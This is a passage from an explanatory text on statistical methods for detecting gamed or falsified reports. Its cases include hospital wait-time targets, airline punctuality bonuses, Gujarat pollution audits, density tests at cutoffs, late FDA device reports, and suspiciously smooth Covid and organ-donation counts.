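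Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week had to pay about $300 for every late patient, more than twice the average of $140 it received for treating a patient. The recorded waiting times had a very large spike at four hours.

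Gruber and colleagues give several reasons to think that false times do not fully explain this spike. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points. If changing the times were easy, these hospitals would presumably have changed a few more and avoided the fines. This argument is not conclusive, because the hospitals may already have been changing as many as they dared. A check of the last digits of the waiting times suggested that less than 1% of records were wrong, but it would not detect staff who picked varied and plausible times.

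They also observe that hospital admissions rose sharply just before four hours, which they consider inconsistent with a simple change in the records. On its own, that rise could still come from false times, because patients who stay longer in an emergency department are usually more likely to need a hospital bed. If a clerk changes an admitted patient's time from 4 hours 20 minutes to 3 hours 55 minutes, the admission is counted at the shorter time, which raises the admission rate just before four hours even though doctors have done nothing differently.

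The study's main calculation separates two effects on the admission rate. The composition effect is the change caused by having different patients in a time slot. The distortion effect is the change caused by doctors treating the same patients differently because of the target.

Gruber and colleagues first used the excess-mass method, with an excluded window from 180 to 400 minutes, to estimate how many patients recorded between three and four hours would have waited longer without the target. They then fitted a smooth curve to the admission rate at each waiting time. If only the composition had changed, the admission rate between three and four hours would be

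ρa + (1 − ρ)b

where ρ is the share of these patients who would have left in that hour anyway, a is the admission rate expected for them, and b is the rate expected for the patients who would otherwise have stayed longer. In an invented example, 80% of the patients would have left in that hour anyway, with an admission rate of 30%, and the other 20% would have had a rate of 50%. The expected rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%. If doctors actually admitted 40%, the remaining six percentage points are the distortion effect. False times alone should produce no distortion effect, because changing a time does not put anyone in a hospital bed.

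The real data showed a distortion effect. Doctors admitted 4.6 percentage points more patients than the change in composition could explain, an increase of 12.2%. They also ordered about 0.1 more tests, such as X-rays and blood tests, per patient. Patients affected by the target waited 21 minutes less on average, and those whose waits staff cut from over four hours to within four hours waited 59 minutes less.

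Deaths within 30 days of the visit fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year the reduction was 3.1%. The dates of death came from the Office for National Statistics, so emergency staff could not have improved these figures by changing their own records.

The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, probably caused the fall in deaths. Among patients with more severe diagnoses, the target reduced waits more and mortality fell the most, but admissions did not rise more than for other patients. When the rest of the hospital was crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but its effects on waits and mortality were similar.

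These estimates assume that the patients whom staff hurried were similar to those who stayed beyond four hours. Gruber and colleagues tested this by applying the same calculation to characteristics that treatment cannot change. They found no significant difference in age or in how many patients came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would tend to make the estimated fall in deaths too small. The lack of reliable national data on waiting times from before the target is a more basic difficulty, because it makes the study depend on its fitted curves. The results were similar when Gruber and colleagues changed the shape of the curve and the start of the excluded period.

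Some of the extra effort did not help patients. Patients admitted because of the target did not spend significantly more time in hospital or have significantly more procedures, so doctors seem to have admitted many of them just to meet the four-hour limit. The target raised total costs over 30 days by about 5%. The spike at four hours therefore reflected both faster care that appears to have saved lives and admissions made mainly to meet the target.

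### Times recorded by people and by machines

If machines record some values and people record the rest, the analyst can compare the two sets of records. A pile-up that appears only in the manual records is probably false, while one that appears in both is at least partly real.

The Department of Transportation ranks airlines each month by the share of their flights that arrive late. In February 1995, Continental Airlines began paying each full-time employee $65 for every month in which the airline ranked among the top five of ten. TWA introduced a similar bonus in 1996. After these changes, both airlines had many more flights delayed by exactly 14 minutes.

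Forbes and colleagues studied how long flights took to taxi to the gate after landing. They predicted each flight's delay from its landing time plus the usual taxiing time. Continental flights with a predicted delay of 15 to 16 minutes took 13% less time to taxi, or about 47 seconds less, than flights with a predicted delay of less than ten minutes. They also took less time than flights that were 25 or more minutes late. An airline that only wanted to spare its passengers long delays would have had more reason to hurry the latest flights.

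The bonuses seem to have mattered. Airlines without them did not hurry flights near the limit in this way, and neither did TWA before its bonus. Three other airlines introduced bonuses after 2000, but paid them only for first place, or for first or second, in a ranking of 17 to 20 airlines. Forbes and colleagues found no gaming at these airlines, probably because staff had little chance of earning the money.

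A false arrival time would also look like fast taxiing. If a plane reached the gate 15 minutes late and an employee wrote down 14, the recorded taxiing time would be a minute too short. Some planes recorded their arrival automatically and could be used as a check, but Forbes and colleagues did not know which ones. They guessed from people's habit of rounding, and classified a plane's arrival times as manually recorded if more than 5% of its flights in any year had a recorded delay of exactly zero. The rule put 85 of Continental's 441 planes and 22 of TWA's 241 in the manual group.

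Flights near the limit had unusually short taxiing times in both groups, but the effect was stronger for the manual planes. The effect for the automatic planes suggests that ground crews sped up some flights. The stronger effect for the manual planes suggests that employees also misreported some times, although the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the planes' age or the airports they used.

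The classification was also imperfect. Forbes and colleagues required little evidence to call a plane manual, to keep manual planes out of the automatic group. When they applied the same rule to Continental's fleet after the airline had switched entirely to automatic recording, they still classified about 3% of the planes as manual. Misclassifying automatic planes as manual makes the two groups look more alike than they are, but it does little to weaken the finding that automatic planes sped up too.

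Real effort can still give a misleading picture of performance. Simulations by Forbes and colleagues showed that an airline could rise at least one place in the ranking by saving less than a minute on selected flights that were already about a quarter of an hour late. Passengers might then believe that the airline had become more punctual in general.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The most direct way to separate false readings from true ones is a backcheck. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used backchecks in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

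Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. An auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the customer. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

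The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to use these private auditors. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, and the rest continued as before. Under the reform, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by making unannounced visits and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these backchecks took place within ten days of the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

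Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did backchecks at some of the plants under the old system. The results had no effect on the auditors there, so these visits showed how the old system was working.

The results were clearest for particulates, the small particles in smoke from the plants' boilers. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the old system, 73% of audit readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of backcheck readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% did in the backchecks.

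Before these second measurements, the pile-up had two plausible honest explanations. Plants might have saved money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the backchecks should also have clustered just below the limit, but they were spread widely. Duflo and colleagues also point out that emissions vary randomly, so even a plant aiming just below the limit would struggle to land there consistently.

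The share of readings just below the limit was 54 percentage points higher in the audits than in the backchecks, and the share above the limit was 52 points lower. Nearly all of the excess just below the limit therefore matches readings that should have been above it. The audits also had slightly fewer readings well below the limit, perhaps because it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a narrowly compliant figure than to measure a clean plant properly.

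The problem extended beyond particulates. Across all pollutants under the old system, about 56% of backcheck readings complied with the limits, but the share was 29 percentage points higher in the audits. The reform reduced this gap by 23 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 81%. For particulates, 39% of audit readings at reformed plants were just below the limit, compared with 73% under the old system, but this was still well above the 14% in the backchecks.

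Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, so each firm could be compared with itself. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied at reformed plants than at the others. The improvement therefore did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the reformed plants had also cut their pollution, to 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

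The experiment cannot show which part of the reform was responsible. The reformed plants all received the random auditor, the central payment and the possibility of a backcheck, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. But all the reformed plants got the bonus at the same time, so this comparison depends on assumptions about how their reports would otherwise have changed. Duflo and colleagues also think some parts would do little on their own. For instance, a higher fixed fee would not stop a plant from looking for a lenient auditor.

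When choosing plants to backcheck under the old system, Duflo and colleagues gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the reform, so the gap between 73% and 19% may not apply exactly to the rest. The plants they compared were similar in most recorded characteristics.

A difference between an audit and a backcheck also does not prove that the auditor invented the reading. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have turned on their filters or run their boilers less on those days. An honest auditor would then have recorded low pollution, and an unannounced visitor ten days later would have found more. This is unlikely to explain the reform's effect, because the reformed plants also knew their audit dates and, with stricter auditors, had more reason to clean up for the day. But it could explain some of the false compliance under the old system. Only an unannounced measurement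 on the audit day could show how much.

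## What does a gap or jump at a reporting cutoff show?

An organisation that misses a target still records the miss, but a reporting cutoff can keep an event out of the data altogether. English ambulance trusts logged a time for every call, so inspectors could count the calls on both sides of the eight-minute target. If a chemical plant has to report only spills of 100 litres or more, the regulator has no data on smaller spills, and a 110-litre spill that the plant records as 95 litres will be missing too.

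An analyst can test whether the frequency of events jumps at the cutoff if the data include events on both sides of it. When the data stop at the cutoff, the analyst needs other data, such as records from a period with a different rule or a second register of the same events.

### Comparing the two sides

Economists often measure the effect of a programme by comparing people just on either side of its eligibility limit. This comparison can mislead if people can choose their side. To detect this, McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a density test that works for any recorded value with a threshold.

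A simplified version needs only two counts. In an invented example, a company logs all its spills but has to report only those of 100 litres or more. An auditor reads the log and finds 120 spills just below 100 litres and 80 just above. The difference of the logarithms is

ln 80 − ln 120 = −0.41

and its standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is

√(1/80 + 1/120) = 0.14

Dividing the log ratio of −0.41 by its standard error gives a z-value of about −2.8. Chance alone produces a difference this large in about one case in 200. The log ratio corresponds to a ratio of two thirds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.89.

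This version assumes that spills just above 100 litres would honestly be as common as spills just below. Small spills are usually more common than large ones, so part of the difference may be an ordinary decline. McCrary's test allows for a slope. It starts with a histogram of very narrow bars, none of which straddles the cutoff. It then fits lines to the heights of the bars, separately on each side, giving the most weight to the bars nearest the cutoff. If f₋ is the height that the left-hand line reaches at the cutoff and f₊ the height on the right, the test estimates

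θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

with a standard error of

√[(24/5) × (1/nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

Here n is the number of observations and h is the bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff within which observations count.

Allowing for a slope makes the estimate much less precise. The product n × h × f₊ is roughly the number of observations within one bandwidth above the cutoff, so McCrary's formula is the two-count formula with its variance multiplied by 4.8. If the 120 and 80 spills were all those within one bandwidth and their frequency was flat on each side, the standard error would be 0.32 and the z-value only −1.3, well within the range expected by chance. The auditor would need nearly five times as many spills to match the precision of the two-count formula.

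A wide bandwidth uses more data but may smooth over details near the cutoff. McCrary's automatic rule fits a curve to the histogram on each side of the cutoff and calculates a bandwidth from the curve's shape. He prefers that researchers inspect the histogram and choose the bandwidth themselves, using the rule as a guide and reporting how far they departed from it. In simulations with unmanipulated data, his test had a false alarm rate of 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%, even with samples of only 1,000.

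McCrary tried the test on two sets of votes. In 16,917 elections to the US House of Representatives, he found no significant jump at the point where the Democratic candidate wins, as one would expect if nobody can steer a popular vote that precisely. In 35,052 House votes on bills and other business since 1857, proposals passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two. The estimated θ was 0.52, or 6.6 times its standard error.

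A jump, like a pile-up, can appear even when every record is accurate. In those votes, members know how their colleagues are likely to vote, can trade favours, and tend to bring a bill to the floor when they expect it to pass narrowly. McCrary mentions an American discrimination law that covers only firms with 15 or more employees. An employer could avoid the law by not hiring a 15th.

The test can also miss gaming that moves cases across the cutoff in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers who fail some pupils who narrowly passed, because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number who narrowly failed. This changes many marks but leaves the number of pupils on each side of the cutoff the same. A safety manager might understate the size of some spills to avoid a report and overstate others to support an insurance claim.

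### Later versions of the test

Statisticians have since tried to make the test depend less on fitted lines. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) explains that, very close to a cutoff, a smooth distribution should put about half of the observations on each side. Bugni and Canay use this idea in *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018). Their test checks how a fixed number of observations nearest the cutoff split between the two sides, and they provide a rule for choosing that number from the data. If 17 of the nearest 50 spills lie above the cutoff, 50 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. Using more observations increases the test's power, but it also includes spills farther from the cutoff, where an ordinary slope in the distribution can affect the split.

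In *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings*, Firmin (2026) instead measures the distances between neighbouring observations. If spills are rarer above the cutoff, they are farther apart there. Firmin finds that this test's performance depends less on how many observations are chosen than that of Bugni and Canay's test, and that the two perform similarly when Bugni and Canay's uses a good number.

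Many safety indicators, such as deaths or days off work, are whole numbers, so they cannot come arbitrarily close to a cutoff. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) proposes a digit test for such data. It also describes an earlier solution by Frandsen (2017), which counts the cases on each side of the cutoff, and mentions a set of tests from 2020 that estimate the density without first grouping the data into bars.

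### A jump or a very steep slope

Even in theory, none of these tests can reliably distinguish a jump from a very steep continuous fall. In the invented spill log, the company had about 12 spills per litre of size just below 100 litres and 8 per litre just above. Suppose that at a second company the frequency also falls from 12 to 8, but continuously, between 99.999 and 100 litres. The two distributions differ only within that thousandth of a litre, and only about one log in a hundred of this length would contain a spill in that range. Any test that usually flags the first company must therefore usually flag the second as well, even though the second has no jump.

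Bertanha and Moreira (2016) set out the general form of this problem in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*. If distributions without a jump can come arbitrarily close to a distribution with one, no test can detect the jump more often than its false alarm rate. A test with at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging any continuous distribution, however steep, has at most a 5% chance of detecting a real jump. They mainly apply this result to jumps in average outcomes, such as pupils' later exam results on either side of a pass mark, but the same reasoning applies to the frequencies in a density test.

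The test works again if we assume a limit on how steep the slope can be without gaming. For exam results, Bertanha and Moreira think it reasonable to assume that one extra point on an earlier test raises the later average by less than one point. For spills, an auditor can argue that no physical process makes a spill of 100 litres a third less likely than one of 99.999 litres. The false alarm rates in McCrary's simulations are then a fair guide, because he used gently curved distributions.

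But checking the assumption requires knowledge of the plant. If the company stores its chemicals in 100-litre drums, a leaking drum cannot spill more than 100 litres, so the frequency of spills will drop above that volume even if reporting is honest.

Most commonly used tests cannot distinguish a heap on one exact value from a very narrow hump, but Bertanha and Moreira show that a test for exact repeats can. They doubt this helps much in practice, because rounding also produces exact repeats, as it did with lead levels in American drinking water.

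### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004 China began a programme to make officials reduce accidental deaths. It gave each province "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident, and exceeding one would hurt its officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) found a sharp discontinuity in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category, which they say suggests manipulation.

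Generous ceilings would not explain this pattern. If the government had set them somewhat above the usual number of deaths, most provinces would have ended up below their ceilings, but the number of provinces would have fallen smoothly as totals approached and passed the ceiling.

Real safety work is also an unlikely explanation for a sharp break, because accidents, like the Gujarat factories' emissions, are partly random. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 400 deaths a year, and its officials improve safety until they expect exactly 400. Chance moves the total up or down by about 20, and by more if single accidents kill several people at once. The province has roughly a 10% chance of recording 396 to 400 deaths, and almost the same chance of recording 401 to 405. Safer mines and roads alone would therefore leave about as many provinces just above the ceiling as just below it.

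Officials can also produce a break without false reporting. If the count is 390 in late November, for example, they can close the most dangerous mines until the new year. Monthly figures would help distinguish such closures from false reporting. If officials held back reports of December deaths and filed them in January, reported deaths should be unusually high that month. If they closed mines, deaths should return to normal in January, unless the mines rush to make up for lost output. Deaths that officials moved into another category or never reported would not appear in the January figures.

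Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that gave municipal officials safety incentives of their own. They suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. But a municipal official with such an incentive has a reason to hide deaths as well as prevent them. The larger fall may therefore reflect both safer workplaces and less complete reporting, which makes it weaker evidence of safety than the break at the ceiling is of manipulation.

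### When events below the cutoff never appear

None of these tests work on a register that includes only events at or above the cutoff, because it will have no events below the cutoff whether or not anyone cheats. Analysts have three substitutes, but each relies on an assumption that they cannot check using the register.

Suppose a regulator lowers the reporting limit for spills from 100 litres to 50. A plant no longer gains anything by recording 110 litres as 95, because it would have to report the spill either way. If plants had been doing this, reports of spills just above 100 litres should rise. For example, reports of spills of 100 to 119 litres might rise from 120 in the year before the change to 200 in the year after.

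This comparison assumes that the spills did not change and that plants did not become more careful about reporting. The second assumption is doubtful because a new rule usually comes with publicity and training. The analyst can check it with spills far above both limits. If reports of spills over 500 litres rose by 10%, the same improvement would raise the 120 to 132, leaving 68 spills that plants had probably hidden. This correction is imperfect because large spills are harder to hide, so better reporting may add few of them. If some plants still want to avoid reports, a new shortage should also appear just above 50 litres.

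**Extrapolation from larger events.** Few plants can hide a very large spill, so the analyst can fit a curve to the counts of large spills and extend it down to the cutoff. Suppose a national register contains 250 spills of 400 to 800 litres and 500 of 200 to 400 litres. The number doubles when the size halves, so the analyst expects 1,000 spills of 100 to 200 litres. If the register contains only 600, then 400 are missing.

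The doubling is an assumption. If the true number of spills rises by only half at this step, the analyst should expect 750, and 150 are missing. The excess-mass estimator also relies on an assumed curve, but that curve has data on both sides of the threshold. The estimate is less certain when there are few spills. The shortage in the invented register is more than four standard errors from zero, but it would be only 1.4 with a tenth as many spills in every class. Extrapolation also assumes that plants report all their large spills, so it misses omissions spread evenly across all sizes.

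**Matching against another register.** A second list of the same events can reveal omissions of every size. Suppose employers report 300 workplace injuries in a region, hospitals record 200, and 120 injuries appear on both lists. Employers therefore reported 60% of the injuries that hospitals saw. If they reported the same share of all injuries, the true total is

300 × 200 / 120 = 500

The two lists together contain 380 different injuries, so another 120 appear on neither.

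The calculation assumes that an injury's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. Serious injuries are more likely to reach both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. Matching errors make it too high, because a misspelt name can make one injury look like two and reduce the overlap. Both lists must also cover the same workers and period.

Matching can also help distinguish gaming from carelessness. Suppose employers must report any injury that keeps someone off work for more than three days, and the second register records the length of each absence. A careless employer should forget to report four-day and four-week absences about equally often, or perhaps forget gradually more often as absences get shorter. An employer who shortens absences to avoid reporting will mostly omit those of four or five days. Among injuries that the second register confirms,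 a sharp shortage of reports just past the cutoff is therefore much stronger evidence of gaming than a low total.

### Deadlines as cutoffs in time

A reporting deadline is also a cutoff, but it applies to delay instead of size. American medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning about them. The European Union allows 15 days for most serious incidents, ten for deaths and two for serious threats to public health, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators.

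A spike of reports on the last permitted day is weak evidence of gaming, because busy people often finish work when it is due, and a report filed that day is still on time. If the spike fell at 15 days in Europe and 30 days in the United States, matching each deadline, it would show only that staff work to the deadline.

The date that starts the reporting clock deserves more suspicion, because the manufacturer records it. Suppose a pump fails on 3 March, a hospital complains on 10 March, and the manufacturer reports the failure on 23 April, 44 days after the complaint. If staff enter 24 March as the day they learned of the failure, the recorded delay is 30 days and the report appears to be on time. One sign of this would be a growing interval between events and their recorded discovery, while the interval between recorded discovery and report stayed just within the limit. Customers who complain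 slowly would also lengthen the first interval, so an auditor should compare some of the recorded discovery dates with the hospitals' letters.

With event, discovery and report dates together, an analyst can separate several kinds of delay that look alike in a monthly total.

| What the manufacturer did | Discovery dates | Report dates |
|---|---|---|
| Reported promptly | Spread out, like the events | Spread out, soon after discovery |
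| Held reports back | Spread out, like the events | One large batch, long after discovery |
| Searched its old records | One cluster, long after the events | One large batch, soon after discovery |
| Entered false discovery dates | Later than customers' complaints | Spread out, just within the deadline |

### Late reports on medical devices

In a 2025 study in *The BMJ*, Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million device reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the main results.

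| Time from discovery to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The dates show that 600,497 reports were late, including 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that number includes all the reports with missing or invalid dates. The late share is 13.5% if all of those reports were on time and 29% if they were all late. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, explains that some of the invalid dates implied that the FDA had received a report before the manufacturer knew of the event. Such dates may be typing errors, but they make it impossible to calculate the delay.

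Two thirds of the late reports were more than six months old. If staff had just been a little slow, most late reports should have arrived soon after day 30, with fewer and fewer after that.

Many late reports also arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports, or about 42,000. Its manufacturer submitted all of these in the month it recalled the device. It had steadily sent other reports on time throughout the period, so a general breakdown in its reporting system is unlikely. Everhart said in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that batches suggest manufacturers "might be sitting on this information", though perhaps "not in a nefarious way".

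Manufacturers can have innocent reasons for filing reports in a batch. They may need time to verify an event, or a recall may prompt them to look again at old complaints. Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps, accounted for a quarter of all late reports. It told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review that followed a March 2020 inspection and covered 2 million service records dating back to 2018, and that they were not delayed customer complaints.

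That explanation matches the third row of the table of delays, where the discovery dates cluster at the time of the search. But Everhart and colleagues could count a report as late only if its discovery date was more than 30 days before the FDA received it. So Becton Dickinson must have either entered earlier dates, perhaps those of the original service records, or taken more than a month to turn its findings into reports. The distribution of its discovery dates would show which. If they are spread evenly from 2018, the company was counting from when it first held the information, even if nobody there had recognised its importance.

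MedTech Dive also describes a less innocent case. Before Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021, it had accumulated thousands of reports about them without telling the FDA, according to an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica.

Three manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports, but this alone does not show that they were the slowest, since a company that files many reports will also file many late ones. Rates are more informative than counts. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those for the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest. Higher-risk devices may take longer to investigate, or their makers may have more to lose from a report. The study could not determine manufacturers' motives.

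The true delays may be longer than these figures, because the data contain only reports that had arrived by the end of 2022. If a manufacturer learned of a death in November 2022 and reported it a year later, that report is missing from the study. For the same reason, delays for the most recently discovered events in any such register look shorter than they are. To find out whether delays are getting shorter, an analyst should count only reports that arrived within a fixed time of discovery, such as 180 days, and leave out events discovered in the last 180 days of the data.

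Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to require the discovery date. This would shrink the undated group, but manufacturers would still supply the date. They also propose adding each device's unique identifier to insurance claims and electronic health records. Regulators could then look for device failures in records that manufacturers do not write, and find some of the events that manufacturers never reported.

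## When is a series of reported counts too smooth to be real?

An analyst who has only an organisation's monthly totals cannot look for events missing near a cutoff, but can still check how much the totals vary. Accidents are partly random, so honestly reported counts go up and down even if nothing about the plant changes. A series of counts is underdispersed if it varies less than expected from chance alone. Underdispersion can be a sign that someone invented the totals or moved events between months.

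### How much an honest count varies

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 workers, and each has a 0.4% chance of an accident in any month. The company should expect 40 accidents a month on average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For one worker, who has either one accident or none, it is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of an accident. The variances of independent events add up, so the variance for the whole company is

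10,000 × 0.004 × 0.996 = 39.84

This variance is almost the same as the mean, because 1 − p is almost 1. As events become rarer and more people are at risk, the count approaches a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the mean is 40 accidents a month, the typical distance from it is √40, or about 6, so about 70% of months should have between 34 and 46 accidents.

The workers need not all face the same risk. A roofer may be ten times as likely as a clerk to have an accident, and the total will still be close to Poisson if every individual risk is small. But the accidents must be independent, and they are not if one gas leak injures five people. (Repeated safety tests of one AI model are not independent either, since they share the same model and often the same questions.)

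The dispersion statistic compares the variance of a series with its mean:

D = (n − 1)s² / mean

Here n is the number of periods and s² is the variance of the counts. If the counts are Poisson and the underlying risk is constant, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of n − 1. A D much lower than n − 1 means the series is too smooth.

Suppose a plant reports these invented accident counts for twelve months: 38, 42, 40, 37, 43, 40, 36, 40, 42, 44, 38, 40. They do not look especially odd, but their mean is 40 and their variance is only 6, so

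D = 11 × 6 / 40 = 1.65

Honest counts would give a D of around 11. Chance would produce a value of 1.65 or less about 6 times in 10,000.

With twelve months of counts, the test has little power to detect milder smoothing. If staff halve the variance, from 40 to 20, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects this about 39% of the time. With three years of monthly counts, the power rises to about 88%. If staff leave out accidents at random, D does not fall, because the remaining count is still Poisson.

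### Daily Covid deaths

In *Underdispersion*, Kobak (2022) applied this reasoning to the Covid figures that the World Health Organization collected from 237 countries and territories. In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 deaths. The mean is 794.7, and the variance is 10.6. Kobak simulated a million Poisson weeks with the same mean, and only seven varied so little. The dispersion statistic D is 0.08 on six degrees of freedom. A value that low would occur by chance about once in 100,000 weeks, which is similar to the simulated rate.

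American deaths that week had a mean of 1,657 and a variance of over 135,000. The United States counts deaths by the day they are registered, so its figures rise and fall with office hours. Kobak also found greater-than-Poisson variation in countries that count deaths by date of death, including Belgium, Spain and Sweden.

He tested cases and deaths separately in each of 100 weeks, from March 2020 to January 2022. A 5% threshold would flag about five weeks by chance in a country with unmanipulated counts, so he classed a country as underdispersed only if it failed the test in at least 15 weeks or in four consecutive weeks. A Poisson series has a 0.0007 probability of meeting either condition, so he could expect almost no false alarms among 237 countries.

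Seventeen countries failed on deaths, including Russia, Turkey, Egypt, Serbia and Venezuela. Qatar, Tajikistan and the United Arab Emirates failed only on cases. Within Russia, 82 of 85 regions failed, many for much longer than the 12 weeks in which the national total failed. None of the 60 public health jurisdictions in the United States failed.

Growth in the epidemic may explain why Russia's regions failed for longer than the country as a whole. If deaths average 800 a day and rise by 2% a day, the rise alone gives a week of daily counts a variance of about 1,200, more than the Poisson variance of 800. In a region with ten deaths a day, the same growth adds only about 0.2 to a Poisson variance of 10. A trend can therefore hide smoothing in a large total while leaving it visible in the smaller counts that make up the total.

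Kobak thought it unlikely that the counts were smooth because countries had reached the limit of their testing capacity and reported the same maximum every day. Most of the underdispersion was in deaths, and these countries were reporting far more cases than deaths. In many of the smooth weeks, the country also reported lower figures than it had earlier, so it could evidently process more.

He then compared the results with excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the usual level. All eight countries with the highest ratios of excess deaths to reported Covid deaths failed his test. Across 113 countries, the correlation between underdispersion and undercounting was 0.41. Lebanon, Mongolia and Qatar failed the test but had little or no undercount.

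Kobak concluded that deliberate tampering was the most likely explanation, although he allowed that officials might have spread deaths across days without malicious intent. The excess deaths strengthen the case that the figures were wrong, but they are weaker evidence of intent, because a poorly funded health ministry might both miss many deaths and process its paperwork at a steady daily rate.

### China's organ donation totals

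Unusual smoothness can also mean that a series follows a simple formula. In 2010, China began to replace organs from executed prisoners with organs from voluntary donors, and its officials reported rapid growth in donations. In *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data casts doubt on the credibility*, Robertson, Hinde and Lavee (2019) argued that someone had used a quadratic equation to produce the yearly totals.

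They fitted quadratic curves (y = ax² + bx + c) to China's official numbers of donors, kidney transplants and liver transplants from 2010 to 2016. The R-squared values, which measure the share of a series' variation that the curve accounts for, were 0.9993, 0.9995 and 0.9989, where 1 is a perfect fit. They did the same for 50 other countries, and the closest fit had an R-squared of 0.987. They did not use a formal significance test at first, because nobody knows how closely an honest donation programme should follow a curve.

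After Robertson and colleagues had drafted their paper, a Chinese official announced a 2017 total of 5,146 donors. With this figure included, they found that a simpler formula, y = 108x², where x is the number of years since 2010, fitted the donor totals almost as well as the full quadratic. They took this as confirmation, because data are less likely to match a formula by accident when it has only one adjustable number.

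The table compares the formula with the official figures, including the 2019 total from Global Times' *A total of 24,112 organs have been donated in China*.

| Year | Reported donors | 108x² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 34 | 0 | +34 |
| 2011 | 132 | 108 | +24 |
| 2012 | 433 | 432 | +1 |
| 2013 | 849 | 972 | −123 |
| 2014 | 1,702 | 1,728 | −26 |
| 2015 | 2,766 | 2,700 | +66 |
| 2016 | 4,080 | 3,888 | +192 |
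| 2017 | 5,146 | 5,292 | −146 |
| 2018 | 6,316 | 6,912 | −596 |
| 2019 | 5,818 | 8,748 | −2,930 |

These totals vary more around the formula than Poisson variation would produce, so they are not underdispersed. For a growing series, the dispersion statistic is the sum of the squared differences between reported and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. From 2011 to 2017 the sum is about 36, while Poisson variation would give about 6. The argument for falsification therefore depends on the simple shape of the growth.

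R-squared also tends to be higher for series that grow a lot. Chinese donations rose from 34 to 4,080 in the years of the original fit, so a gap of 60 donors between the data and the curve hardly lowers it. A country whose donations stayed near 500 would have a low R-squared even if each year were within ten donors of the curve. Robertson and colleagues partly address this by also comparing the size of the errors, and report that China did not fit the pattern of the other countries on that measure either.

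The 2017 figure is weaker confirmation than they suggest. Their original curve, extended by a year, predicts about 5,630 donors, nearly 500 more than China reported. They chose the simpler formula after seeing the new total, and R-squared had fallen to 0.9969. By 2019, before the pandemic could have had much effect, the reported total was a third below the formula. The total was still only 5,628 in 2022, according to Global Times. The pattern did not last, but the earlier figures could still have been fabricated, since officials could have stopped using a formula.

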